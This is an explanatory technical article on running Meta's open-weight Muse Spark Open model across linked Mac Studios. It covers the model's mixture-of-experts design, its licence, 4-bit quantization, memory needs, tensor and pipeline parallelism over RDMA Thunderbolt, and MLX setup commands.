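# Running Meta's Muse Spark Open on Two Mac Studios: The Meta-Apple Collaboration of October 2026

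## What Meta and Apple released in October 2026

Muse Spark Open is a large language model from Meta that takes in text, pictures and sound and writes text in reply. On 15 October 2026 Meta put the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, online. Anyone with enough computer memory can download them and run the model without going through Meta. Companies normally run models of this size in data centres, but Meta and Apple worked together to get this one onto the Mac Studio, Apple's compact desktop computer. Two of the largest Mac Studios, joined by a cable, are enough to hold it.

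Meta's announcement that day, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), gave the model's size, download locations and a short description of the Mac setup. Apple released a new version of MLX, its open-source framework for running and training models on its own chips, the same day. It also published a technical article, *Local and Distributed Large LLM Inference with MLX and RDMA* (2026), with measurements of Muse Spark Open on two and on four linked machines.

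The two chief executives then exchanged posts on X, which *Apple and Meta team up to run Meta's 816B Muse model* (Rijo, 2026) reproduces in full. Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the model "runs great on new Mac Studios thanks to work with @johnternus and Apple". John Ternus, who had succeeded Tim Cook at Apple six weeks earlier, congratulated the team and added that the Mac Studio "keeps pushing the boundaries of on-device AI". Apple issued no press release. The two companies, which had been at odds over ad tracking since 2021, had worked together for several months.

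### What 816 billion parameters means

Suppose someone types this request: *Write a function that tells me whether a year is a leap year.* The software first splits it into about fourteen tokens, which are short pieces of text, often whole words and sometimes parts of words. The model then works out which token should come next, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the function is finished.

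Muse Spark Open predicts the next token by doing arithmetic with its 816 billion parameters, also called weights. Training adjusts these numbers, using an enormous amount of text and other data, until the model's predictions are good. More parameters usually make a model more capable, and they always take up more memory.

Meta used a design called a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the model's 816 billion parameters. If every token had to pass through all of them, a desktop computer would generate text very slowly. The model consists of many layers, which a token passes through in order, and most of each layer is divided into small sub-networks called experts. A component called a router selects a few experts for each token, and the rest are not used. *What Muse Spark Open's 816B size means for developers* (Owen, 2026) cites the launch notes of Hugging Face,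 the main website for sharing models, which list 256 experts in each layer, of which the router selects 8.

As Owen explains, each expert has learned whatever pattern training happened to push towards it, and the router selects experts separately for every token in every layer. The word "expert" is therefore misleading, since none of them specialises in a subject such as calendars or programming languages. When the model processes "leap" in the example, it may use one set of eight experts in the first layer and a quite different set in the second, and it may use different sets again for "year".

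The model uses 42 billion parameters for each token, called its active parameters, or about 5 percent of the total. This share is higher than 8 in 256 because the parts of the model outside the experts process every token. The experts hold about 97 percent of all the parameters, so the eight used in each layer account for roughly 25 billion active parameters, and the shared parts supply the rest. Some outlets, including Voorhees (2026) in *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, an Over 800 Billion Parameter Model*, give the active figure as 40 billion, but Meta's figure is 42 billion, which is included in the download's full name, Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B.

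Apple also tested Mistral Medium 3.5, from the French company Mistral. It has 128 billion parameters, less than a sixth as many as Muse Spark Open. But it is a dense model, which means it uses all of its parameters for every token, so each token involves about three times as many parameters as in Meta's model. Mistral's model still fits on one Mac Studio, while Meta's does not. All of the experts in Meta's model have to stay in memory because nobody can tell in advance which ones the router will select for the next token.

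The model accepts text, images, audio and video, which can be mixed in one prompt and all become tokens. According to Owen, sound takes 12.5 tokens per second, so an hour-long recording takes 45,000. All this material must fit in the model's context, the text and other input it can use when it writes the next token. Meta puts the maximum at 1 million tokens. The leap-year request uses a tiny fraction of that, but a programmer who wanted the function to fit into an existing project might include thousands of files with the request. Meta built the model for coding and for agentic tasks, in which a model carries out many steps by itself, running programs and checking the results as it goes.

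### From prompt to answer

Answering a prompt has two phases, and they put different demands on a computer.

In the first, the model reads the prompt. All fourteen tokens of the leap-year request are available from the start, so the chip can process them together. How long this takes depends mainly on how fast the chip can do arithmetic. Apple measures it as the time to first token, the wait before any writing appears. The wait is short for one sentence but much longer if a large codebase comes before it, even if the model writes the same function.

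In the second phase, the model writes the function one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For each token, the chip has to fetch the active parameters from memory and calculate with them, using a partly different set of experts each time. The speed of writing therefore depends mostly on how quickly the chip can read its memory. The mixture of experts helps most in this phase, since the chip reads only 42 billion parameters for each token.

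Muse Spark Open is also a reasoning model, so it writes out its reasoning before it answers. Users can set the effort from low to extra high, but they can't turn reasoning off. Even a request for a leap-year function produces some reasoning tokens, which take as long to generate as any others.

When the model runs locally, both phases happen on a machine the user controls. With an ordinary chatbot, the leap-year request travels over the internet to a data centre, where the provider's computers read it, write the answer and send it back. With a local model, the weights are stored on the user's disk and loaded into memory, and the request stays on the user's own hardware. After the download, the model needs no internet connection to answer, though an agent that searches the web still does.

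### Open and closed models in the Muse family

Meta became known for open models through Llama, a series whose weights people could download. In April 2026, it released the first Muse Spark as a closed model. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* describes it as the first AI model Meta had released without open weights. People could use it through Meta's website and app but could not run it themselves.

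Meta made two releases in August that led up to October's. It released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model designed for local use, with open weights, and it updated its closed model to Muse Spark 1.2. Muse Spark Open is version 1.2 with further safety training, as Riley (2026) reports in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*. Meta can add filters and other guardrails to a model on its own servers, but a downloaded copy comes without them, so Meta trained this version to be safer without them. *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), by Meta's engineers on PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building AI models, adds that the open model has the same base as Muse Spark 1.3, which Meta runs itself. The base is the model before the last rounds of training, which shape how it behaves.

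Muse Spark Open is not Meta's best model. Shortly before its release, Meta had launched two closed models, Wonder and Wonder Full (The Straits Times, *Meta unveils new ‘open’ AI model to rival Chinese competition*, 2026). Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, calls Muse Wonder the more advanced system and reports that Meta wants to keep it proprietary. The Muse agent, an assistant from the same family that can work inside advertisers' ad accounts, is also closed. Muse Wonder and the Muse agent still run only in the cloud, and someone who buys the Macs gets only Muse Spark Open on them.

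Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, supports Meta's narrower claim to have the most capable US open-weight model. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026), he ranks it as the strongest American open model by a wide margin. He also places it behind the best Chinese open models.

### Where the model runs

Muse Spark Open is supported on two Mac Studios with 512GB of memory each or four with 256GB each, a total of 1,024GB either way. Each machine needs the M5 Ultra, Apple's newest chip for the Mac Studio. A single 512GB machine doesn't have quite enough memory, because the weights take up about 493GB even when compressed and the model needs working space on top of that.

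Meta's announcement presents the two-machine version as available immediately, but only the software was. Voorhees reported on launch day that Apple planned to release the 512GB Mac Studio at the end of the year and had not yet announced its price. The 256GB model already had a price, but a buyer who wanted to start in October would have needed four of them.

Meta lists optimizations for chips from AMD, Intel and Nvidia as well as Apple, and support in seven software packages for running models, including MLX. Much of the engineering Meta describes is unrelated to Apple. PyTorch reports new low-level routines that run individual operations between 1.03 and 3.95 times as fast as earlier code on Nvidia's GB300 data-centre chip. On AMD's MI350, the routines raise the model's overall output by 3 percent. In Hugging Face's launch examples, which Owen relays, the full-precision model runs on 32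 of Nvidia's H200 processors, and a compressed copy runs on a single server with the newer B200.

Most people who try the model will probably never own hardware that can hold it. They can send the leap-year request to a hosting company, which runs the model in its own data centre and charges for use. Meta names seven such services, including Together AI, Fireworks AI and Groq. Companies that want to manage their own copy on rented machines can get the weights through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Either way, the model doesn't run locally, and the prompt goes to the host, whereas a prompt to Meta's chatbot goes to Meta.

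### The licence

Anyone who downloads the weights accepts the Muse Model License, which Meta wrote for this model. Meta says the license has "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free. According to Riley, developers pay nothing to adapt the model or ship it inside their own software, but a company needs a separate agreement with Meta if it both sells the model as a hosted service and has taken in more than $20 million in gross revenue over a 12-month period.

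A company needs the agreement only if both conditions hold. A programmer who has the model write leap-year functions owes Meta nothing, and neither does a firm that builds an adapted copy into an accounting program. A small hosting start-up can sell access without the agreement until its revenue passes the threshold. According to Riley, a large manufacturer that runs the model for its own staff would not need the agreement either, whatever its revenue, because it isn't selling the model as a service. The clause applies to large cloud businesses, which could otherwise earn a good deal from Meta's work without paying for it.

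Two other terms apply more widely. Products built on the model must carry the label "Built with Muse Spark Open", and Meta forbids military and critical-infrastructure uses. A hospital or water company would be wise to have a lawyer read the definition of critical infrastructure before installing the model.

These restrictions are the main reason to call the model "open weight" and not "open source". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, does not accept licences that exclude particular fields of use, and this one excludes at least two. The other reason is that open source means people can get the material from which a program is made. For a language model that would include the training data, but Meta's announcement lists only the weights and tools for running and tuning them. A user can run the leap-year request, examine all 816 billion weights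 and train them further, but can't find out which examples of code the model learned from or rebuild it from scratch.

Meta's own people use "open weights" and "open source" loosely. The PyTorch post has "open weights" in its title but later calls the model a top "open source choice for safety". The distinction has practical consequences. According to Hugging Face (2026), Meta released the smaller Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that allows any commercial use and sets no revenue limit. A company that runs both models on the same Mac therefore has two quite different sets of obligations.

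Converted copies of the larger model keep the original license. Unsloth, which repackages models for other software, has released a version for llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers. Its download page, *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, lists the Muse Model License.

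## How the model fits into the memory of two Mac Studios

Two Mac Studios can't hold Muse Spark Open in the format Meta trained it in. Meta's original files use BF16, which stores each parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes. The model's 816 billion parameters therefore take up 1,632GB, and the two machines have only 1,024GB of memory between them.

The solution is quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits but makes most weights slightly inaccurate. At 8 bits, the weights would take 816GB and barely fit in two machines, and the chips would have to read twice as much memory for every token as they do at 4 bits. At exactly 4 bits, the weights would take 408GB.

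Apple ran the model in a 4-bit format called NVFP4 and gives its size as about 493GB, which is 85GB more than the multiplication gives. The way NVFP4 works explains about 51GB of the difference, but something else must account for the other 34GB.

### One block of weights, worked by hand

A 4-bit number has at most 16 possible values. In Nvidia's NVFP4 format, these are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. Most weights are far smaller than 6, and their usual size varies across a model. NVFP4 therefore divides the weights into blocks of 16 and gives each block its own scale factor, a number that turns the 4-bit values back into weights of the right size. MLX's version of the format also uses blocks of 16, according to the download page for NuMind's *NuExtract3-mlx-nvfp4*, a small model converted for Macs.

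Suppose that the largest of the 16 weights in a block, ignoring minus signs, is 0.12. The software chooses the scale so that this weight lands on 6, the highest value available. Since 0.12 divided by 6 is 0.02, the scale is 0.02. (NVFP4 also rounds the scale to 8 bits, which this example ignores.) The software then divides every weight in the block by 0.02 and picks the nearest of the available values. Here are six of the 16:

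| Original weight | Divided by 0.02 | Nearest 4-bit value | Weight the model will use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.120 | 6.00 | 6 | 0.120 |
| 0.098 | 4.90 | 4 | 0.080 |
| 0.041 | 2.05 | 2 | 0.040 |
| −0.031 | −1.55 | −1.5 | −0.030 |
| 0.007 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.010 |
| 0.002 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

The worst error is in the second row. The format has no value between 4 and 6, so 0.098 comes back as 0.080. According to the page for an unrelated model, *Muse-12B-NVFP4-4over6*, this shortage of large values is one of the main downsides of 4-bit floating-point numbers. That model's makers used a method called Four Over Six, which also tries a scale that puts the largest weight on 4 and keeps whichever of the two scales gives the smaller error. In the example, that scale would be 0.03, and 0.098 would come back as 0.090. The method takes no extra memory, since each block still has one scale.

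The errors in individual weights are quite large. *Muse Glimmer 30B NVFP4*, the page for a compressed copy of Meta's smaller open model, reports an average error of 9.5 percent of the original value. The same page reports a higher average, 11.6 percent, for a format that uses 4-bit whole numbers in blocks of 128, because each scale has to fit many more weights. These errors partly cancel out when a model adds up thousands of products, so only tests of the finished model can show how much its answers suffer.

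The scales push the average above 4 bits. Each block of 16 weights takes 64 bits for the values and 8 for the scale, for a total of 72 bits, or 4.5 per weight. The whole model would consist of 51 billion such blocks at 9 bytes each, or 459GB. NVFP4 also has one scale for each large table of weights, but these take up almost no space.

### The other 34GB

Apple's 493GB works out to about 4.8 bits per parameter, most likely because some parts of the model are still at 16 bits.

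People who compress Meta's models often leave some parts uncompressed. vLLM's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, a guide to running the smaller model with the vLLM software, lists an NVFP4 copy at 25GB, although storing the whole model at 4 bits would take about 15GB. It attributes the difference to three uncompressed parts: the table that turns tokens into numbers, the output layer that turns numbers back into tokens, and the part that processes images. Red Hat AI's *Muse-Glimmer-30B-NVFP4* lists the same three exceptions for its own copy.

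The two token tables in Muse Spark Open would explain only a small part of the gap. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a collection of fact sheets on language model design, lists the model's vocabulary as 202,048 tokens and its width, the number of values that represent each token inside the model, as 8,192. Two tables of that size hold 3.3 billion parameters, and leaving them at 16 bits would add about 5GB.

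About 24 billion parameters, or 3 percent of the model, would have to be at 16 bits to account for all 34GB. The experts hold about 97 percent of the parameters, so the rest of the model is roughly that size. Apple's total is therefore consistent with a copy in which only the experts are compressed. The match is approximate because the 97 percent figure is rounded. If the experts' true share were 98 percent, such a copy would take about 482GB.

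All of this is inferred from a single total, which other mixtures of precision or a mistake in units could also produce. Computer memory is measured in binary gigabytes, which are about 7 percent larger than the decimal gigabytes used for most file sizes, so 459 binary gigabytes equal about 493 decimal gigabytes. The converted model's configuration file would show which explanation is correct, since it records how each part is stored.

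### Why unused experts take up memory

The 42 billion active parameters would take only about 24GB at 4.5 bits each, which a cheaper computer could hold, but the set of active parameters changes with every token.

Muse Spark Open has 15,872 experts across its 62 layers, and each token uses 496 of them. If the router used all experts evenly, the 14 tokens of the leap-year request would use about 36 percent of them, and 100 tokens would use about 96 percent. Real routers use some experts more than others, so the numbers would differ somewhat, but a fairly long prompt still uses most of the model.

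Leaving the experts on the Mac's internal drive and fetching them when the router picks them would be slow. The selected experts amount to about 14GB for each token, which would take almost a second to read from a drive at 15GB per second. Memory in the M5 Ultra delivers 1.2TB per second. Some people run large models on small machines by keeping the most frequently used experts in memory, which reduces how often the software reads from the drive, but every expert that isn't in memory still causes a delay.

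### Unified memory

In most desktop PCs built for AI, the main processor and the graphics card have separate memories. The graphics card does nearly all of a language model's arithmetic, and it works fast only with data in its own memory. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top consumer card, has 32GB, so 493GB of weights would fill 16 of them, with little room for anything else. A PC can keep part of a model in its main memory and send it to the card piece by piece, but the connection to the card is much slower than the card's own memory.

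A Mac's processor and graphics chip share one pool of memory, called unified memory. The software loads the weights once and the graphics chip reads them in place, so the size of the model a Mac can run depends on its total memory.

*A weekend with Apple's Mac Studio with M3 Ultra* (Weinbach, 2025) compares the previous generation of the Mac Studio with a PC that had an RTX 5090. The card is the more powerful graphics processor, as Weinbach says, but it ran out of memory on a model with 32 billion parameters and a context of 128,000 tokens, even with 4-bit weights. The Mac ran the same test without trouble. DeepSeek R1, which has 685 billion parameters, takes around 350GB at 4 bits, and only the 512GB Mac Studio could run it out of the four machines compared. The speeds are a poor guide to the hardware, since Weinbach used different software on the PC and couldn't get Nvidia's own optimized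 package to work. The memory limits depend less on software, because no package could fit a 350GB model into the card's 32GB.

### The record of the context

Besides its weights, a model needs memory for the text it is processing. When Muse Spark Open writes the next token of the leap-year function, each layer compares the current position with earlier tokens, using two lists of numbers for each one, called a key and a value. The key helps determine how relevant the token is, and the value holds the information the layer takes from it. Recalculating all the keys and values for each new token would be very wasteful, so the software stores them in the KV cache.

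The cache grows with the context, and Raschka estimates it at 248KiB per token (a KiB is 1,024 bytes). It takes up about 3.5MB for the fourteen tokens of the leap-year request, but would be more than half the size of the compressed weights for a context of 1 million tokens.

The true figure is probably much lower, because 248KiB is exactly 4KiB for each of the 62 layers, as if they all kept the whole context. By Raschka's own count, only 16 layers look at all of it. The other 46 have a sliding window, which means that they look only at the most recent tokens, and the software can discard older keys and values for these layers. Raschka doesn't give the length of the window. In Muse Glimmer, which has the same pattern of three sliding-window layers to one full layer, it is 2,048 tokens, according to Hugging Face. If the larger model uses the same length, the cache comes to:

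| Tokens in context | All layers keep everything | 46 layers keep only 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 2.1GB | 0.9GB |
| 65,536 | 16.6GB | 4.7GB |
| 1,048,576 (the maximum) | 266GB | 69GB |

Doubling the assumed window length would add only 0.4GB to each row of the right-hand column. Both columns assume 16-bit keys and values, and storing them in 8 bits would halve the figures.

Programs also differ in when they allocate this memory. Weinbach found that llama.cpp reserved space for the entire context at the start, so a 19GB model occupied about 51GB as soon as it loaded. MLX took 19GB at first and more only as the context filled up, so a one-sentence prompt in MLX doesn't take up the memory needed for a million-token context.

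The last large item is intermediate results, the numbers each layer computes and passes on. Apple's tests of smaller models give some idea of how much memory these results need. Qwen 3.8, which has 27 billion parameters, used up to 68GB at a context of 65,536 tokens. Its weights take 54GB at 16 bits, and its cache should take about 4.3GB by Raschka's figures. That leaves roughly 10GB for intermediate results and everything else the program needs. Mistral Medium 3.5 used up to 158GB in the same test, 30GB more than its weights.

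### One machine, two or four

On a single 512GB Mac Studio, the 493GB of weights would leave 19GB. A context of 65,536 tokens would take about 5GB of that, and if Muse Spark Open needs 10GB for intermediate results, as Qwen seems to, only 4GB would remain for macOS and other programs. With Mistral's 30GB of extra memory, the total would already exceed 512GB. If Apple's 493GB is in decimal gigabytes, the margin is wider, because the machine has about 550GB of memory in those units. Apple still concludes that the model can't fit.

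A Mac also doesn't normally let its graphics chip use all of the memory. On Weinbach's 256GB machine, the limit was 192GB, or three quarters. The same share of 512GB is 384GB, well short of the size of the weights. Owners can raise the limit with a system command, and Meta states that the M5 Ultra's graphics chip can use up to 512GB, but macOS can't use whatever memory the graphics chip takes.

Splitting the model in half puts about 247GB of weights on each 512GB machine, which fits comfortably even with a limit of 384GB per machine. That leaves about 275GB across the two machines for the cache and intermediate results, which is ample for a context of 65,536 tokens. A full million tokens would also fit if the sliding-window layers discard what they no longer need. If every layer kept everything, the cache would take 266GB, nearly all of the remaining space, and the owner would probably have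 to raise the limit.

Four 256GB machines would each hold about 123GB of weights. With the limit at three quarters of memory, each graphics chip could use 192GB, so the combined space left over would again be about 275GB, but four copies of macOS would have to run instead of two. Two 256GB machines would fail for the same reason as one with 512GB. Running the model at its original 16 bits would take at least four 512GB machines, and the buyer would have to raise the limit on those too.

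Two linked Mac Studios can hold a model of up to a terabyte, but their memory is unified only inside each Mac. Each graphics chip reads its own 512GB directly, and anything it needs from the other machine comes through a much slower cable. When Apple (2026) introduced the M5 Ultra machines in August, it advertised a "vast shared memory pool" across linked Macs. Meta goes further and writes that two of them "behave like one supercomputer with a terabyte of unified memory", which is accurate only as a measure of how large a model they can hold.

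## How linked Mac Studios share the work

Each Mac Studio can read only its own half of Muse Spark Open at full speed, so the two machines have to divide the calculation as well as the weights. MLX can do this through pipeline parallelism, which gives each Mac half of the layers, or tensor parallelism, which gives each Mac half of every layer.

Suppose the model is writing the leap-year function and has got as far as `def is_leap(year`. The software looks up the latest token, "year", in a table and gets a list of 8,192 numbers that represents it. Each of the 62 layers in turn adjusts the list using the earlier tokens and the selected experts, without changing its length. After the last layer, the model turns the list into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks a high-scoring token, in this case probably a closing bracket.

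### Half of the layers on each Mac

In pipeline parallelism, the first Mac holds layers 1 to 31 and the second holds layers 32 to 62. The first Mac runs the list for "year" through its layers and sends the resulting list, about 16KB at 16 bits per number, over the cable. The second Mac runs it through the remaining layers and produces the closing bracket. It must send the bracket back before the first Mac can start on the next token, so each token needs only two short messages.

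Each Mac is idle half the time. The second Mac waits while the first works on "year", and the first waits once the list has crossed the cable. Their work can't overlap because the first Mac needs the closing bracket before it can start on the next token. Two Macs therefore write no faster than one Mac with enough memory would. Apple's *Explore distributed inference and training with MLX*, a 2026 developer conference session, confirms that pipeline parallelism doesn't make a model run faster. If several people use the pair at once, the first Mac could start on one person's token while the second finishes another's. That would raise the total output but wouldn't speed up any individual answer.

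Apple's October article calls pipeline parallelism "extremely simple to implement", though. It also works over a slow connection. LocalAI, an open-source program for running models locally, has an experimental feature that uses it by default over an ordinary network. The feature's guide, *MLX Distributed Inference*, recommends using as few machines as will hold the model, because each one adds to the delay.

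### Half of every layer on each Mac

In tensor parallelism, both Macs start with the same 8,192 numbers for "year" and both go through all 62 layers, but each has only half of the weights in each layer. This is possible because most of a language model's arithmetic consists of multiplying numbers by weights and adding up the products, and two machines can share a long sum. Suppose that one number in a layer's output is the sum of four products:

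3 × 2 + 1 × 4 + 5 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 19

The first Mac has the weights for the first two products and gets 10. The second has the other two and gets 9. The Macs send each other these partial results, and both add them to get 19. They do this for all 8,192 numbers in one exchange, called an all-reduce. The exchange can't wait until the end, because the model needs the finished totals for its next step, which rescales the whole list according to how large its numbers are.

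Each layer has two main parts, and each part normally ends in one of these sums. The first part, attention, compares "year" with the tokens before it. It has many separate units called heads, so each Mac can take half of them and cache only their keys and values. The second part contains the experts. MLX LM, Apple's package for running language models with MLX, normally cuts every expert in half, so both Macs work on all eight experts the router selects. If each Mac held whole experts instead, the router might pick six on one machine and two on the other, and the second Mac would finish early and wait.

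If MLX LM splits Muse Spark Open in the usual way, the two Macs have to add their results together twice in each of the 62 layers, which makes 124 exchanges per token. Both Macs work at the same time, and each reads only half as many weights as a single Mac would, so the calculation itself takes roughly half as long. But each Mac has to wait at every exchange for the other's numbers.

After the last layer, both Macs have the same scores, and each can pick the next token itself. Chat software usually picks partly at random, so the two machines must use the same random numbers. Otherwise one might continue the function with a closing bracket and the other with a comma, and they would be working on different texts from then on. MLX LM gained a fix for this in January 2026, according to Releasebot's *mlx-lm Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

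### RDMA over Thunderbolt

Thunderbolt is the high-speed connection that Macs use for displays and external drives, and people have long been able to link two Macs with it. Weinbach (2025) explains in *Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster* that before macOS 26.2, released in December 2025, such a link worked like a fast Ethernet network. Every message passed through the networking system and took up processor time, even if it contained only a few numbers.

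Since macOS 26.2, Macs with Thunderbolt 5 have also supported RDMA (remote direct memory access). It moves data directly from one machine's memory to the other's, avoiding most of the work the processor and operating system would otherwise do. To turn it on, the owner opens the Settings app on each Mac, searches for "RDMA", switches on "Enable RDMA over Thunderbolt" and restarts the machine.

RDMA by itself only moves data. Apple also wrote JACCL, an open-source library that uses RDMA for operations such as the all-reduce. MLX calls JACCL whenever the Macs have to combine their results.

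Geerling reports in *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio* that RDMA cut the delay from 300 microseconds to less than 50 on Mac Studios with the older M3 Ultra chip. Noqta, a company blog, also starts from about 300 microseconds but puts the delay with RDMA at 3 to 9. Weinbach reports a 99 percent reduction, which would bring 300 microseconds down to 3. These figures are compatible, since Geerling gives only an upper limit. But Noqta also cites the 99 percent figure and may share a source with Weinbach, so Geerling's number is safer.

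The pause at each exchange is somewhat longer than the cable delay. Apple says the graphics chip does the calculations while the main processor handles communication, so every exchange also involves a handover between them inside each Mac. MLX has a setting that speeds up this handover, which Apple calls critical for work spread over several machines.

### Why delay matters more than capacity

Apple advertises Thunderbolt 5 at up to 120 gigabits per second (15GB per second), which is the maximum in one direction. When equal amounts of data travel both ways, as in an all-reduce, the limit is 80 gigabits per second (10GB per second) each way.

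A 16KB list takes about 1.6 microseconds to cross at that rate, but the fixed delay before it arrives could be up to 50 microseconds, even with RDMA. Over all 124 exchanges, doubling the cable's capacity would save about 0.1 milliseconds, while reducing the delay from 300 to 50 microseconds would save 31 milliseconds.

To see whether that is a lot, compare it with the time the chips spend reading weights. The active parameters take up about 24GB in 4-bit form, which an M5 Ultra can read in 20 milliseconds. In pipeline parallelism the Macs take turns, so the full 20 milliseconds count. In tensor parallelism they read at the same time and need only 10. The following times are an illustration, which leaves out everything except reading weights and waiting for messages:

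| Delay per exchange | Pipeline: 20 ms of reading and 2 exchanges | Tensor: 10 ms of reading and 124 exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| 300 microseconds | 20.6 ms | 47.2 ms |
| 50 microseconds | 20.1 ms | 16.2 ms |
| 9 microseconds | 20.0 ms | 11.1 ms |

With the old delay, splitting every layer would more than double the time per token. It speeds the model up only when the delay drops below about 80 microseconds, which RDMA makes possible. Pipeline parallelism hardly benefits from RDMA because it has only two delays per token to shorten.

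The reading times in the table may be too low. If only the experts are in 4-bit form, as the size of Apple's copy suggests, the chips have to read about 48GB per token and both reading times double. At the old delay, tensor parallelism would then take 57 milliseconds and the pipeline 41. At 50 microseconds, they would take 26 and 40, so the faster method at each delay stays the same.

Weinbach's test on four M3 Ultra machines points in the same direction. Kimi K2, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, wrote 5 tokens per second over the standard connection and 25 with RDMA, a saving of 160 milliseconds per token. That is much more than the illustration would predict. With four machines, one sum can require several messages in a row, which would explain at least part of the gap. Weinbach doesn't say how the software split the model in either case, so the comparison doesn't establish how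 long each exchange takes.

Capacity matters when the model processes a long prompt, because each exchange then carries 8,192 numbers for every token. For the 14 tokens of the leap-year request, that is about 230KB per exchange, which still takes only 23 microseconds to send. For a codebase of 65,536 tokens, the 124 exchanges total about 133GB in each direction, which takes 13 seconds at 10GB per second. Pipeline parallelism would transfer data for the same prompt only once, sending about 1GB in a tenth of a second. MLX LM can process a long prompt in smaller portions, but this doesn't change the total amount of data sent.

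antirez, the programmer who created the Redis database, bet that tensor parallelism was "not viable at all" at the speeds available between two Apple computers, and told readers to look up NVLink, the much faster connection between Nvidia's data-centre chips. For long prompts this is a reasonable worry. For writing, it turned out to be wrong. In Apple's conference session, four M3 Ultra machines wrote nearly three times as fast as one with Qwen 3.6, a model of 27 billion parameters, and Apple's October tests used tensor parallelism for Muse Spark Open on both two and four machines.

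### Connecting two or four machines

Two Mac Studios need one Thunderbolt 5 cable between them. With four, there is a choice between a mesh and a ring.

In a mesh of four Macs, a cable connects each Mac directly to every other, which takes six cables and three ports on each machine. The M5 Ultra Mac Studio has up to six Thunderbolt 5 ports, which leaves some free for displays and drives. Data travels between any two Macs in one step, which keeps the delay low for the many small messages that tensor parallelism requires.

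In a ring of four Macs, each Mac connects only to its two neighbours, which takes four cables in total. A message to the Mac on the opposite side has to go through one of the others, which adds delay. But the owner can use the free ports to run two or three cables to each neighbour, which increases capacity.

Four Macs wired as a mesh can also pass data around in a ring, because the mesh includes every cable a ring needs. Apple says that JACCL automatically uses the mesh for short messages and the ring for long ones. For running Muse Spark Open on four Macs, the mesh is the obvious choice, since it needs only two more cables than a ring.

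The Macs also need an Ethernet or Wi-Fi connection to find each other and start the program. The model's data then travels over Thunderbolt. *EXO deployment on Mac Studio network with MLX RDMA over Thunderbolt 5* (2026), a project report from UMFT, a medical university in Timișoara, Romania, describes this arrangement on four Mac Studios. The university used exo, a free program built on MLX that simplifies cluster setup. It connected the Macs in a full Thunderbolt mesh for the model and used Ethernet to find machines and check that they were still running. It got the cluster running stably and tested several large models in both pipeline and tensor mode.

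### The commands

In its session, Apple demonstrates the setup on four M3 Ultra machines controlled from a MacBook. The commands below adapt it to two Mac Studios, named `studio-1` and `studio-2`. Both need MLX and MLX LM installed, RDMA switched on, and remote login enabled. Remote login lets the MacBook start programs on them through SSH, the standard tool for controlling another computer from the command line.

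The first command describes the cluster:

```bash
mlx.distributed_config \
    --hosts studio-1,studio-2 \
    --output two-macs.json \
    --env MLX_METAL_FAST_SYNCH=1 \
    --auto-setup \
    --backend jaccl
```

The command checks that it can reach both Macs, then examines their Thunderbolt ports to find out which machine is connected to which. With the `--auto-setup` option, it also turns off Thunderbolt Bridge, the feature that makes the cable work like Ethernet, and sets up the link for RDMA. Without this option, it prints these network changes for the owner to check and make by hand. The `--env` line turns on the faster handover between graphics chip and processor. For a ring of four machines, the last line would end in `jaccl-ring`.

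The result is a short text file, called a hostfile, that looks roughly like this:

```json
[
  {"ssh": "studio-1", "ips": ["10.0.0.1"], "rdma": [null, "rdma_en5"]},
  {"ssh": "studio-2", "ips": ["10.0.0.2"], "rdma": ["rdma_en5", null]}
]
```

Each line gives a Mac's name, its address on the ordinary network and the Thunderbolt port that connects it to each machine in the cluster. The entry for the Mac itself is `null`, because it needs no cable to reach its own memory.

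The second command starts the model on both machines:

```bash
mlx.launch --hostfile two-macs.json -- \
    /path/to/mlx_lm.chat \
    --model /path/to/muse-spark-open-nvfp4 \
    --max-tokens 2048
```

Everything after the double dash is the command for chatting with a model on a single Mac. MLX LM splits the weights and coordinates the machines, and the user can type the leap-year request. MLX LM uses tensor parallelism unless the user adds `--pipeline` at the end, which only some models support.

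Meta's original files are too large for two Mac Studios, so the user needs a 4-bit copy, although Meta says that MLX "pulls the weights directly from Hugging Face". MLX LM has accepted NVFP4, a 4-bit format, since January 2026. Each Mac may also have to download its own copy, as happens with LocalAI. Downloading 493GB at one gigabit per second takes a little over an hour, or twice that if both Macs share the connection.

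The chat command is enough for a quick test. A coding agent has to send requests from another program, which it can do through the server included in MLX LM. The server has been able to run a model across several machines since February 2026.

### One supercomputer with a terabyte of memory

Meta's description of the two Macs as one supercomputer is about right from the user's side, since one command starts the model and the answers appear in one window. The comparison also has some basis in the hardware. Supercomputers are mostly built from separate machines, each with its own memory, and many use RDMA to exchange data.

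Calling their memory unified is less accurate, because in a truly unified terabyte it wouldn't matter where a weight was stored. An M5 Ultra reads its own memory at 1.2TB per second, while the cable carries 10 to 15GB per second, which is 80 to 120 times slower. If one Mac ran the whole model by itself, it would have to fetch the half of the active weights stored on the other Mac through the cable, about 12GB for every token. That would take around a second, compared with 10 milliseconds from its own memory.

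The setup works because the weights never cross the cable. Tensor parallelism sends about 2MB in each direction per token, and pipeline parallelism sends a small fraction of that. MLX has to plan the split so that nearly everything each chip needs is in its own half of the memory.

Other software isn't divided automatically, so a simulation that needs 700GB of memory can't use both Macs unless its programmers split the work between them. Apple has made JACCL available separately for people who want to do this. The model also needs both Macs to keep running. If one restarts while the model is writing the leap-year function, the other can't finish the function because it has only half of every layer.

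### What Apple and Meta each contributed

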